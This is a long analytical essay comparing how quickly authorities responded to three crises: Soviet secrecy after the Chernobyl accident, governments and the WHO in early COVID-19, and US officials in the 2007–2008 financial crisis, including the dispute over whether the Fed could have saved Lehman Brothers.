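By Monday evening the leadership knew that the accident was severe, so ignorance cannot explain what it withheld after that. Geist used declassified Ukrainian archives to show that Soviet institutions had different priorities. The civil defence organisation urged prompt measures to inform and evacuate people, while the party and the KGB worried more about the threat to their legitimacy than about public health.

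In Kiev, a city of two million people, radiation began to rise sharply on 30 April. The May Day parade went ahead the next day. A senior Ukrainian official later blamed Moscow for insisting on it, but her statements contradict one another. Officials closed the city's schools only around 6 May, according to a timeline from Cal State LA. On 8 May, party propagandists received a circular claiming that the authorities were informing the population "promptly and fully", with orders to destroy it after reading.

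In May the authorities extended the evacuation to the area within 30 kilometres of the plant, and by 11 June they had moved more than 90,000 people in all and sent 201,000 schoolchildren and students from Kiev and its region to camps, according to Higginbotham. Gorbachev first spoke to the country about the accident on 14 May.

Information about people's health also became less reliable on its way up. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the Politburo's secret papers in 1991, found that on 8 May the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. On 12 May more than 10,000 people were in hospital. Doctors then began to discharge them in large numbers, and she suspects that the new limits were the reason. Higginbotham found a coded telegram of 21 May in which a deputy health minister told Ukrainian doctors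 to record vascular dystonia, a nervous complaint, for patients who had been exposed to radiation but showed no acute sickness, and to leave out the radiation. Such orders also mislead the officials who give them, because the statistics they later receive are false.

Soviet secrecy predated the accident and had left people unprepared. In February 1979, the Central Committee received a KGB report on faults in the plant's construction, according to the Wilson Center's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). Gubarev found that Pripyat had no emergency evacuation plan. At the Politburo meeting, Dobrynin suggested learning from nuclear accidents in the United States. Nobody in the minutes mentioned Soviet specialists' own long experience with contaminated land, which the acting head of the agricultural academy reminded Gorbachev of in 1989.

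The leadership again concealed what it knew. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), Shcherbina told the Politburo in July 1986 that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous" and that operators' mistakes were only part of the cause. The next day the KGB circulated a list of secret topics that began with the true reasons for the accident.

### Iodine-131 and the value of an early warning

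Reactors produce large amounts of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine. When it falls on grass, cows eat it and it passes into their milk. The human thyroid absorbs iodine, and because a child's thyroid is small, it receives a high dose from a given amount. *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018), a paper from the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), attributes the raised thyroid doses in children near Chernobyl almost entirely to fresh milk they drank in the first few weeks. Officials could have prevented much of this exposure by telling parents to use powdered or stored milk.

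Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so the warning lost value quickly. Suppose that all the iodine falls on a meadow on one day and that a child drinks milk from it every day afterwards. The share of the child's total dose that a warning on day *t* can still prevent is

2^(−*t*/8)

A warning after three days prevents 77 per cent of the dose, one after eight days prevents half, and one after 18 days, when Gorbachev spoke, prevents 21 per cent. The first days of delay therefore do the most damage, whereas in an epidemic the last days do. The real decline was less regular. Large releases continued until about 6 May, which made late warnings somewhat more useful than the formula implies, but rain and new growth also reduced the iodine on the grass, which made them less useful.

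In Sweden, officials kept cows indoors until tests showed that the grass was safe. The highest iodine levels in dairy milk were mostly about a tenth of the permitted limit, although one sample from a single farm exceeded it. Sweden acted quickly, but it was also lucky that much less iodine fell there than near the plant and that most dairy cows were still in their winter stalls at the end of April. In the Soviet Union, some people got detailed protective advice from Radio Liberty, the Western station now part of RFE/RL.

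UNSCEAR counted nearly 20,000 cases of thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2015 in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia, among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Radiation caused only some of these cases. Thyroid cancer becomes more common as people age, and after the accident doctors looked for it more thoroughly and with better equipment. The committee estimated that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among residents who were not evacuated, with an uncertainty range extending at least from 7 to 50 per cent. Applied to the whole count, those figures give about 5,000 cases, with a range extending at least from 1,400 to 10,000.

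The committee reviewed a study of the Russian regions in which radiation accounted for about 60 per cent of thyroid cancer cases among those who had been under five at the time of the accident, and for less than 3 per cent among those aged 10 to 17. Most patients survive this cancer, and of 6,848 cases up to 2005, 15 had proved fatal. An early warning about milk would probably have prevented a large part of the cases that radiation caused, since milk was the main source of exposure and the youngest children were the most affected, but nobody can say exactly how many.

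### Was the evacuation quick?

Soviet officials later defended the timing of the evacuation. A 1989 book for party propagandists, which Geist cites, said that conditions in Pripyat "did not objectively require evacuation" on 26 April. A more moderate defence is that the government acted fast once Shcherbina's commission had proper measurements.

This argument has some merit. The commission decided to evacuate Pripyat within about four hours of its chairman's arrival, and buses took most of the residents out in two and a half hours. Plokhy gives the radiation in the town on 26 April as 14 to 140 milliroentgens an hour. Someone who stood outdoors at the top of that range for the 36½ hours between the explosion and the evacuation would have received about 5 roentgens, far below the official evacuation threshold of 75.

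But those readings leave out a lot. The main square reached 1.2 roentgens an hour that evening, and Geist found that parts of the town were hundreds of times more radioactive than the KGB reported. The readings also measured only radiation from outside the body, so they missed the iodine that people breathed in or drank. Evacuated children, including those evacuated later from other places, received an average thyroid dose of about 900 milligrays (a measure of absorbed radiation), compared with 170 for children who stayed in the contaminated areas. The KGB reported that 26 of nearly 1,000 evacuees who had made their own way to the neighbouring Chernihiv region were in hospital with symptoms of radiation sickness.

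The defence also leaves out the 18½ hours before Shcherbina arrived and the commission began work, half of the 36½-hour total. About 14 more hours passed between the decision to evacuate and the first departures, although the Ukrainian government had ordered the buses the evening before.

Above all, the defence treats evacuation as the only measure available. An evacuation needs buses, routes and somewhere for people to go, so it could be reasonable to wait for good measurements before ordering one. Advising people to close their windows and keep children indoors needs only a radio announcement, and a false alarm would have meant one Saturday spent indoors unnecessarily. A warning about milk would have been just as easy to issue, and a false alarm as minor, in the villages beyond Pripyat, where most of the exposed children lived and no evacuation was coming in those first days.

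## Decision: governments and the WHO in the first months of COVID-19

In the COVID-19 crisis, the longest delay was in deciding to act. Swedish scientists had to infer the Chernobyl accident from their own air filters, but in January 2020 governments could read about the new coronavirus in news reports and in bulletins from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Many governments still waited until March to take strong measures.

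Two official reviews provide most of the record. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is based on a chronology that international experts compiled from published studies, interviews and the WHO's internal correspondence. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported on political decisions in November 2025, and her findings appear in the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

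### From the first cases to the lockdowns

The table counts days from 31 December 2019, when the WHO first heard of the outbreak. A lockdown here means an order to stay at home except for permitted reasons.

| Date | Event | Days since the WHO heard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2019 | First reported case in Wuhan | 19 days before |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases | 0 |
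| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments | 5 |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public | 11 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people | 20 |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down; the WHO's emergency committee fails to agree | 23 |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 10 March | Italy locks down | 70 |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |
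| 16 March | The UK advises people to limit contact | 76 |
| 19 March | California issues the first statewide stay-at-home order | 79 |
| 23 March | The UK locks down | 83 |

Nobody knows when the first person caught the virus. A lawyer at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said that genetic evidence allows any date from mid-October to mid-December 2019. The first clear sign of trouble came on 24 December, when doctors in Wuhan sent a laboratory a sample from a patient whose pneumonia was not responding to the usual treatment. Detection therefore took between 12 days and ten weeks.

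The news then spread quickly. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and a business news site reported one of them the next morning. The WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December. Disease-control officials in Taiwan emailed to ask about the reports, an online network that tracks outbreaks carried a translation, and the WHO's office in China read a public bulletin about 27 cases. All three relied on public information, and none was a notification from the Chinese government under the International Health Regulations. That treaty requires states to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours and to notify the WHO within another 24 if it could become an international emergency.

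Details about the virus came more slowly. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no genome was made public until 11 January. Two days later the WHO published instructions for a laboratory test.

Governments most needed to know whether the virus could spread between people. By the end of December this was likely but not certain, because some early patients had no link to the seafood market where officials first looked for the source. The WHO warned that such spread was possible but kept reporting that there was no definitive evidence of it until 19 January, when its regional office reported limited transmission between people. Chinese experts confirmed it on television on 20 January, and the authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

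Other governments can therefore fairly say that they lacked the most important fact until 20 January. Italy locked down 50 days after that date, California 59 and the UK 63. The UK figure falls to 56 days if counted to the advice of 16 March, which already covered self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. Some places acted a little before their national or state governments. Santa Clara County in California, for example, had its own stay-at-home order in force on 17 March, according to *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*.

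### The emergency committee

The WHO's highest alert was a declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The director-general decides whether to declare one, but must first consult a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January, and its members disagreed both times.

According to the statement the WHO (2020) issued afterwards, the committee knew that China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. It also knew that the virus had passed through four generations of patients in Wuhan, and had a preliminary estimate that each infected person infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. Several members still thought it was too early for a declaration, "given its restrictive and binary nature". Members who were worried but unsure had no middle option to vote for, and the committee asked the WHO to consider creating one. According to Healio's *WHO* (2020), the director-general,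 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that there was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them. Confirmed cases had risen nearly fourteenfold, partly because testing was catching up with earlier infections, but deaths had also risen tenfold. The committee now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one on 30 January.

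The Independent Panel thinks that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, which would make the avoidable delay eight days. It also criticises the WHO for weighing the evidence on whether the virus spread between people instead of telling governments to assume that it did, since most new respiratory viruses that reach this stage are likely to. Both criticisms seem fair, but declaring the emergency eight days earlier probably would not have changed much by itself, because most governments did so little in the 40 days after the declaration. A blunt warning in early January to assume transmission between people might have mattered more, because it could have led health services to test a wider range of patients.

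### Why so little happened in February

The declaration came with sensible advice. According to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), the committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. But this advice was given as temporary recommendations, which are not binding under the regulations.

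The binding duties were much narrower. States had to share information with the WHO, but they did not have to take any measures at home. If they held up international travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, they had to send the WHO a public health justification within 48 hours. The committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade.

Many people also did not realise that the WHO had already issued its highest level of alert. During February there were growing calls for it to declare a pandemic, although the International Health Regulations neither defined nor used that word. Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, partly because he was alarmed at how little governments were doing. Many governments acted soon afterwards, but the word may have had little to do with it, since Italy had locked down the day before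 and hospitals elsewhere were filling up at the same time.

The Independent Panel gives two main reasons for the inaction. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while its severity was uncertain, "wait and see" seemed to have fewer downsides than acting.

Early case counts understated how far the virus had spread outside China, which made waiting seem reasonable to governments. Of the 83 cases recorded outside China by 30 January, only seven involved people who had not been there. But health services were mostly testing people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so they had little chance of finding anyone else. Many governments learned how far the virus had spread only when hospital admissions rose, more than a week after those patients were infected.

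Most of the British delay came before ministers accepted how serious the problem was. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Hallett concludes that limited testing hid the spread of the virus and that the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. It was not clear until 13 March, 68 days after the WHO's alert to governments, that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The lockdown followed ten days later, so a faster procedure for approving restrictions would have removed only a small part of the delay.

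Poor data do not fully excuse the governments' slow response. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett notes that all four governments in the UK knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus, with very many deaths. They could have prepared for that without being sure it would happen. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee, Cobra, in February 2020, and work slowed during the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Hallett and the Independent Panel both call that February a "lost month".

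Waiting to learn more is sometimes the right choice, and researchers have studied when to hold a measure in reserve. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* explains why waiting does not help at the start of a fast epidemic like COVID-19. Governments have effectively no time to learn before they must decide, and they gain that time only once strong measures have slowed transmission. Some governments, mostly in Asia, followed roughly this order, taking precautions in January and February and using the time to study what was happening in Wuhan.

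**Influenza plans.** Hallett's first report, published in 2024, found that Britain had planned for the wrong pandemic, the BBC reported. The country had prepared mainly for influenza, and for a mild pandemic in which the spread of a new virus was inevitable. If nobody can stop a virus, it makes sense to plan for treating the sick and slowing the spread a little, and there is less reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts. Hallett blames this flawed planning for the inadequate test and trace system of 2020. The planning also meant that when the government gave up on merely slowing the virus, it had to turn to a lockdown, which nobody had tested.

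The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own COVID-19 test instead of using the one the WHO had published instructions for. It began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Many of those laboratories soon found that they could not use the kits, because one component could give a positive result on samples without the virus. The CDC later found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

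Other laboratories could not easily fill the gap, because after the government declared an emergency, laboratories needed special authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to use their own tests. Federal officials let laboratories leave out the faulty component from 26 February, and three days later they relaxed the rule on laboratories' own tests. By then, about three weeks had passed since the first kits went out, long enough for infections to grow 128-fold if they doubled every three days.

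The faulty kits were a technical failure, but they also delayed decisions because officials could not see how far the virus had spread. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) gives the American doubling time in the first week of March as 2.68 days. The government declared a national emergency on 13 March, and testing remained limited until the end of April. The kits are unlikely to explain the whole American delay, since Britain and Italy did not depend on them and were also late.

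Politicians have a strong reason to delay closing schools and businesses until hospitals are visibly in trouble. Closures do visible harm at once, and everyone knows who ordered them. The deaths they prevent would have come several weeks later, and nobody can identify the people who were saved. If closures work very well, critics may even conclude that they were unnecessary.

Hallett found that lockdown also did lasting harm, especially to children. Its benefit was less certain in poorer countries. The Independent Panel cites an analysis of more than 80 countries, which found that restrictions on movement did not reduce cases where many people worked informally, since households without savings or remote work cannot stay at home for long. Governments could not quickly buy protective equipment as a less harmful alternative. In early February, Tedros warned of delays of four to six months in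 the supply of masks and protective suits.

These are good reasons to choose measures carefully, but at Europe's growth rate that spring, a government that waited a week faced about five times as many infections.

Decisions that risked little came much faster. By 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit founded in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases, was already sponsoring candidate vaccines. The WHO's declaration came ten days later. If the outbreak had faded, the coalition would have lost some money.

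### Estimates of the deaths from delay

Hallett concluded that the UK should have locked down a week earlier. She reported that a lockdown on 16 March or immediately afterwards would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, written by barristers who represent bereaved families at the Inquiry, puts the reduction at 48 per cent.

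The figure probably comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which has the same difference between its two scenarios. The paper simulated the epidemic in the English regions with different lockdown dates. It estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave and that 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400) would have died if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. By this estimate, an earlier lockdown would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 people, which is much less precise than the figure in the headlines.

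The same team estimated that locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800, with a range of 91,900 to 180,700. The extra week would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, nearly four times as many as locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, another English study, modelled how the epidemic grew using official counts of confirmed cases from 3 March to 1 June 2020. It then simulated starting voluntary social distancing, as well as the lockdown, earlier. In the model, starting both a week earlier cut cases by 74 per cent and total deaths by about 34,000. Starting both two weeks earlier cut cases by 93 per cent.

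In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) combined reported infections and deaths with data on people's movements. They used a metapopulation model, which treats the country as many local populations connected by travel, to estimate how transmission changed in each county. They then simulated the spring again with the same changes in transmission starting earlier.

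Their best-known figures come from the version they released in May 2020, before peer review. According to The Week's *Researchers estimate earlier lockdowns could have prevented tens of thousands*, starting lockdowns a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths, and starting them on 1 March would have prevented about 83 per cent of all deaths up to May. A summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports 62 per cent fewer infections (range 55 to 68) and 55 per cent fewer deaths (range 46 to 62), which fits the one-week scenario. The peer-reviewed version, published that December, also stressed the importance of acting early.

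### How much the models prove

These results depend heavily on the initial doubling time. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain, points out that if the virus spreads at a constant rate before the response begins, the doubling time alone determines the effect of shifting the whole response earlier or later. In that case the simple growth formula applies, and a complicated model with the same assumption must give the same result.

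The table therefore gives the doubling time that would produce each result. It also includes two studies of China and Germany that the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes.

| Place | Source | Change in timing | Result | Doubling time that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | *Key epidemiological drivers* | 7 days earlier | 47% fewer deaths | 7.6 days |
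| England | *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* | 7 days earlier | 74% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
| England | *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* | 14 days earlier | 93% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
| United States | Pei and colleagues, before peer review | 7 days earlier | 62% fewer infections | 5.0 days |
| China | *Transmission dynamics model* | 5 days earlier instead of 5 days later | 41,000 cases instead of 352,000 | 3.2 days |
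| Germany | *Transmission dynamics model* | 5 days earlier or later | At least a threefold difference in cases | 3.2 days or less |

In the second English study, a doubling time of 3.6 days reproduces both results, so the conclusion follows mostly from that growth rate. The study behind the 23,000 figure is more cautious. Its result corresponds to much slower growth, most likely because people had already begun to reduce their contacts before 23 March, so an earlier order would have had less effect.

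The most serious difficulty with such estimates is that people who read about full hospitals stay at home without an order, so estimates that attribute all of the change to the order will exaggerate what an earlier one would have done. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the island of Ireland, found that starting lockdowns earlier would have reduced hospital admissions in most cases, but starting the second one seven days earlier had no clear effect. People's contacts had already been falling before it began.

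The estimates also reveal little about which measures would have saved the lives. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health objected that the American study's model lumped all the measures together and that its results applied largely to densely populated cities. A governor could learn from the study that acting earlier was better, but not whether to close schools or only ban large gatherings.

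All these calculations stop in the late spring or early summer of 2020. The English modellers warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. The government was late again that autumn. Some of the 23,000 people might therefore have died a few months later even with an earlier lockdown. The delay would still have had value, because by June doctors had learned that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was an effective treatment.

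Despite these objections, earlier action would almost certainly have reduced first-wave deaths, because infections were growing quickly in March 2020. The studies differ mainly over how many deaths it would have prevented. But they share so many assumptions that their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same answer independently.

### Could earlier action have avoided a lockdown?

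Hallett rejects the claim that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, since by then they had no acceptable alternative, but she blames them for getting into that position. She thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced restrictions such as self-isolation and social distancing sooner, when there were fewer cases. Critics of lockdowns sometimes treat the Inquiry's estimate as an argument for closing society at the first sign of danger, which is the opposite of what she says.

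The reasoning is plausible. A team of contact tracers who can follow up 100 cases a day can help contain an outbreak of 50 cases a day but will soon fall behind one of 1,000. A mild restriction that only keeps infections from rising is enough when few people are infected, but a government with crowded hospitals needs infections to fall fast. So measures that would have been enough in February were no longer enough in March, and governments that had waited to avoid severe disruption ended up facing more of it.

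The evidence that the lockdown could have been shorter is stronger than the evidence that it could have been avoided. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* estimates that acting a week earlier would have cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, with the same level of new infections at the end. Hallett's suggestion that Britain might have avoided lockdown is a judgement, which she words as a possibility. Britain would have had to start milder measures weeks before 16 March, at a time when officials could not see most of the infections. Those measures would also have worked much better with a testing system that Britain did not yet have.

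## Authority to act: the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008

In the financial crisis, officials could take some measures within hours but needed Congress to authorize others. When money markets froze on 9 August 2007, the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank lent large sums the same day. The US government had no general power to put capital into weak banks until Congress passed a rescue law on 3 October 2008, 421 days later.

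The delay is much shorter if measured from 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The law followed 18 days later, which is fast for a legislature.

| Date | Event | Days since the 2007 freeze | Days since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | BNP Paribas freezes three funds; central banks lend | 0 | |
| 17 August 2007 | The Fed makes its loans to banks cheaper | 8 | |
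| 16 March 2008 | JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear Stearns with the Fed's help | 220 | |
| 7 September | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 395 | |
| 15 September | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | 403 | 0 |
| 16 September | The Fed agrees to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion | 404 | 1 |
| 29 September | The House of Representatives rejects the rescue bill | 417 | 14 |
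| 3 October | The rescue bill becomes law | 421 | 18 |
| 14 October | The Treasury announces capital injections for banks | 432 | 29 |
| 28 October | The first capital reaches the banks | 446 | 43 |

The 421 days include a year in which officials mostly thought loans would be enough, and the 18 days cover only the time after the panic changed their minds. Response latency in the strict sense was shorter than either figure. It was less than a day in August 2007, because the first loans did limit the harm. But loans could not make up for the losses on American mortgages, which had been mounting since early 2007.

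### Lending on the first day

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held American subprime debt, according to Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018). Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Other banks held similar investments, and lenders began to hoard cash.

The European Central Bank met every request for money at 4 per cent that day, lending €94.8 billion in total, and the Federal Reserve supplied $24 billion. Officials gave these figures the next morning in the Fed's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007* (2007). The committee sets American interest rates, but the lending did not need its vote, and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had called the members together only to inform them.

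The Fed could move so quickly because this was routine work, though on an unusual scale. It sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and its New York staff supply cash when the rate rises too far above that target. On the morning of 10 August the target was 5¼ per cent and foreign banks were paying about 6 per cent, so the staff supplied another $19 billion. The interest rate worked as a trigger, like the sea levels in Dutch flood planning, so the staff could act without anyone first having to agree on what had gone wrong.

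A week later, on 17 August, the Fed made it cheaper for banks to borrow from it directly. Guha (2007), in *Fed moves to restore balance*, explained that the Fed was trying to keep its efforts to get markets functioning separate from its management of the wider economy. On the economy, its *FOMC statement* (2007) that day warned only that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably".

### Why officials thought loans would be enough

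Suppose a bank has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $95 billion. If its lenders suddenly want $10 billion back, it may not be able to sell its assets in time. It is then illiquid, and a loan from the central bank solves the problem. If its assets instead fall to $94 billion, it is insolvent, because it owes more than it owns. A loan of $10 billion would now raise its assets to $104 billion and its debts to $105 billion, so it would still be $1 billion short.

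In August 2007 the Fed treated the freeze as a shortage of cash. Bernanke told the committee that subprime assets had stopped trading and nobody knew what they were worth, and that the Fed's cash would give the market a chance to set new prices. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that European supervisors had reported no major bank with a significant solvency problem, "but that doesn't mean there isn't one". Officials considered insolvency, but they had no evidence of it at any large bank and no plan for it. Washington Mutual, one of the two American lenders that worried them that morning, failed in September 2008.

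Officials underestimated the danger for months. Bernanke (2007), in *The economic outlook*, told Congress on 28 March that the effect of the subprime problems on the economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". He reported that borrowers with variable-rate subprime loans were falling behind much more often, but added that these loans made up slightly less than 10 per cent of all mortgages and that most others were performing well. He also warned that the housing slump could be worse than he expected and could spread.

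This conclusion was wrong because the losses spread beyond the original lenders. Financial firms had bundled the loans into securities, sold them around the world and borrowed heavily against them, often through loans due the next day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis, found that officials thought the risk was spread widely when it was concentrated. By one measure, the big investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could ruin them.

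Friedman's recognition lag therefore continued well after the Fed had the mortgage figures, because officials needed to know who would bear the losses and no regular statistics showed this. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, whose value depends on the price of something else, and the New York Fed was still trying to find out about them in August 2008, a month before the firm failed.

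A regulator who asks a bank about its weaknesses can start a run. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, New York Fed officials were "very reluctant" to request copies of Lehman's main derivatives agreements, because word of the request might alarm the firm's trading partners. One of them wrote that even a more general plan to form an industry group might "spook the market". The officials drafted a letter to Lehman's chief executive anyway, but events overtook it.

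The state of the economy was also hard to read. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 5¼ to 2 per cent between September 2007 and April 2008, which was quick by its usual standards. Then it stopped, partly because oil and food prices were pushing up inflation. In June, most members of the committee assumed in their forecasts that rates would start to rise within a few quarters, according to a staff briefing (Federal Reserve, 2008). On 16 September, the day after Lehman failed, they left the rate unchanged. The Irish Times' *Records show Fed on edge during darkest days of 2008 crisis* reports that members feared a cut might be an overreaction.

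The country had by then been in recession for nine months. The NBER committee that dates American recessions announced this only on 1 December 2008, in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), which put the start in December 2007, when employment peaked. Total output was a less clear signal, because one of the two main estimates rose in both the first and second quarters of 2008. The late announcement did not itself delay any action, since the committee keeps a historical record and the Fed does not wait for it. But the mixed figures help to explain why Bernanke was still calling a recession only "possible" in April 2008 (The Washington Times, 2008).

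### What officials could do without a new law

The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided that the regional Reserve Bank making the loan is satisfied with how it is secured.

The Fed used this power in March 2008 for Bear Stearns, an investment bank. Like its rivals, Bear Stearns relied on repos, which are short loans backed by securities. Bankers had considered repos a stable source of money because a lender who is not repaid can keep the securities. That month, however, lenders suddenly refused to renew the loans. The Fed arranged a loan on Friday 14 March. By Sunday evening, JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy Bear Stearns, with the Fed financing about $30 billion of the firm's hard-to-sell assets. The Fed had also created a facility to lend to other investment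 banks, and Congress had not voted on any of these measures.

Bernanke defended the rescue as a one-time move, but within six months the Fed had used the same section of the law to lend to AIG. The Treasury also improvised. After Lehman failed, investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds, which many people treated as bank accounts. On 19 September the Treasury announced it would guarantee the funds, using money that Congress had set aside in 1934 to stabilise the dollar's exchange rate. People then began moving their savings out of banks and into the guaranteed funds, and when the banks complained, the Treasury limited the guarantee to money already in them.

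Some emergency powers were exceptions that Congress had written into law long before. The agency that insures bank deposits must deal with a failing bank in the way that costs the agency least, unless it, the Fed and the Treasury agree that this would endanger the financial system. They first used this exception on Sunday 28 September, for Wachovia, a large bank that had been losing about $1 billion of deposits a day and had decided to seek a buyer only two days earlier. Citigroup agreed that weekend to buy Wachovia and bear the first $54 billion of losses on $312 billion of assets, with the agency covering the rest. Wells Fargo later bought Wachovia instead, without that help.

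The next morning at 9:00, the rate-setting committee met by telephone (Federal Reserve, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008*, 2008). The committee approved raising the amount of dollars it would supply to foreign central banks, for their commercial banks, from $290 billion to $620 billion. The Fed planned to announce the increase at 10:00. A smaller group already had the authority to approve it, and Bernanke asked for a vote only because the sum was so large.

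These measures were fast but not sufficient. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations, told the committee that the strategy was to stretch out the unwinding of debts "so fewer things break", and admitted that things were breaking anyway. Bernanke complained that a merger was one of the few tools he had for dealing with a failing institution. Each merger also made the surviving bank larger and therefore harder to rescue the next time.

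Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, were a partial exception. In July 2008, Congress passed a law that allowed the government to take them over and support them with public money, and the government did so within six weeks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Treasury did not fully understand the companies' condition until August. If the Treasury had waited until then to ask for the law, it would probably have been negotiating with Congress while the companies failed.

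### Could the Fed legally have saved Lehman?

Lehman was the only large financial institution to file for bankruptcy during the crisis. Its lenders rushed to pull their money out in the week of 8 September, and by Friday it had almost no cash. Over the weekend officials nearly arranged a sale to the British bank Barclays, but British regulators would not approve the deal without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. Bernanke has since maintained that the Fed could do nothing more, because Lehman lacked the collateral the Fed legally needed to make a loan.

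Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, rejects this explanation, starting with Lehman's balance sheet. Lehman reported $600 billion of assets and $572 billion of debts, but other financial institutions thought its property and private investments were overvalued by $15 billion to $30 billion. With that correction, its capital was between minus $2 billion and $13 billion, close to the border of insolvency.

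A firm in that position can still have plenty of collateral. About $115 billion of Lehman's debts were unsecured and not due for at least a year. Suppose, Ball argued, that every other lender had demanded repayment at once and Lehman could sell nothing. It would have needed

$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

and it would have had assets worth about $570 billion to pledge. Those assets could have lost a fifth of their value before the Fed lost anything, because the long-term lenders would have borne the first losses.

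Ball thinks Lehman needed much less, about $88 billion to keep going for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion in types of assets that the Fed's facility for investment banks already accepted as collateral. But the Fed refused to let Lehman's London business use the facility, and it let the New York business pledge only assets that had been on its own books on the Friday. A week later it opened the facility to the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

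He also found no sign in the pre-bankruptcy records that officials had discussed whether a loan would be legal. When Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, on 23 September, he said that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" and that investors had had time to prepare. He first mentioned inadequate collateral on 7 October. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. When the commission asked him for the size of the shortfall in dollars, he did not give it.

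The officials reply that Ball underestimates how bad Lehman's position was. According to Bernanke, the New York Fed had told him that Lehman needed much more cash than it had collateral for, and an unsecured loan would have broken the law. He also told the commission that the firm had a "capital hole" and would have failed even with a loan, leaving taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses. Bankers who examined Lehman that weekend could not agree on whether it was solvent. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said long afterwards that he still did not know.

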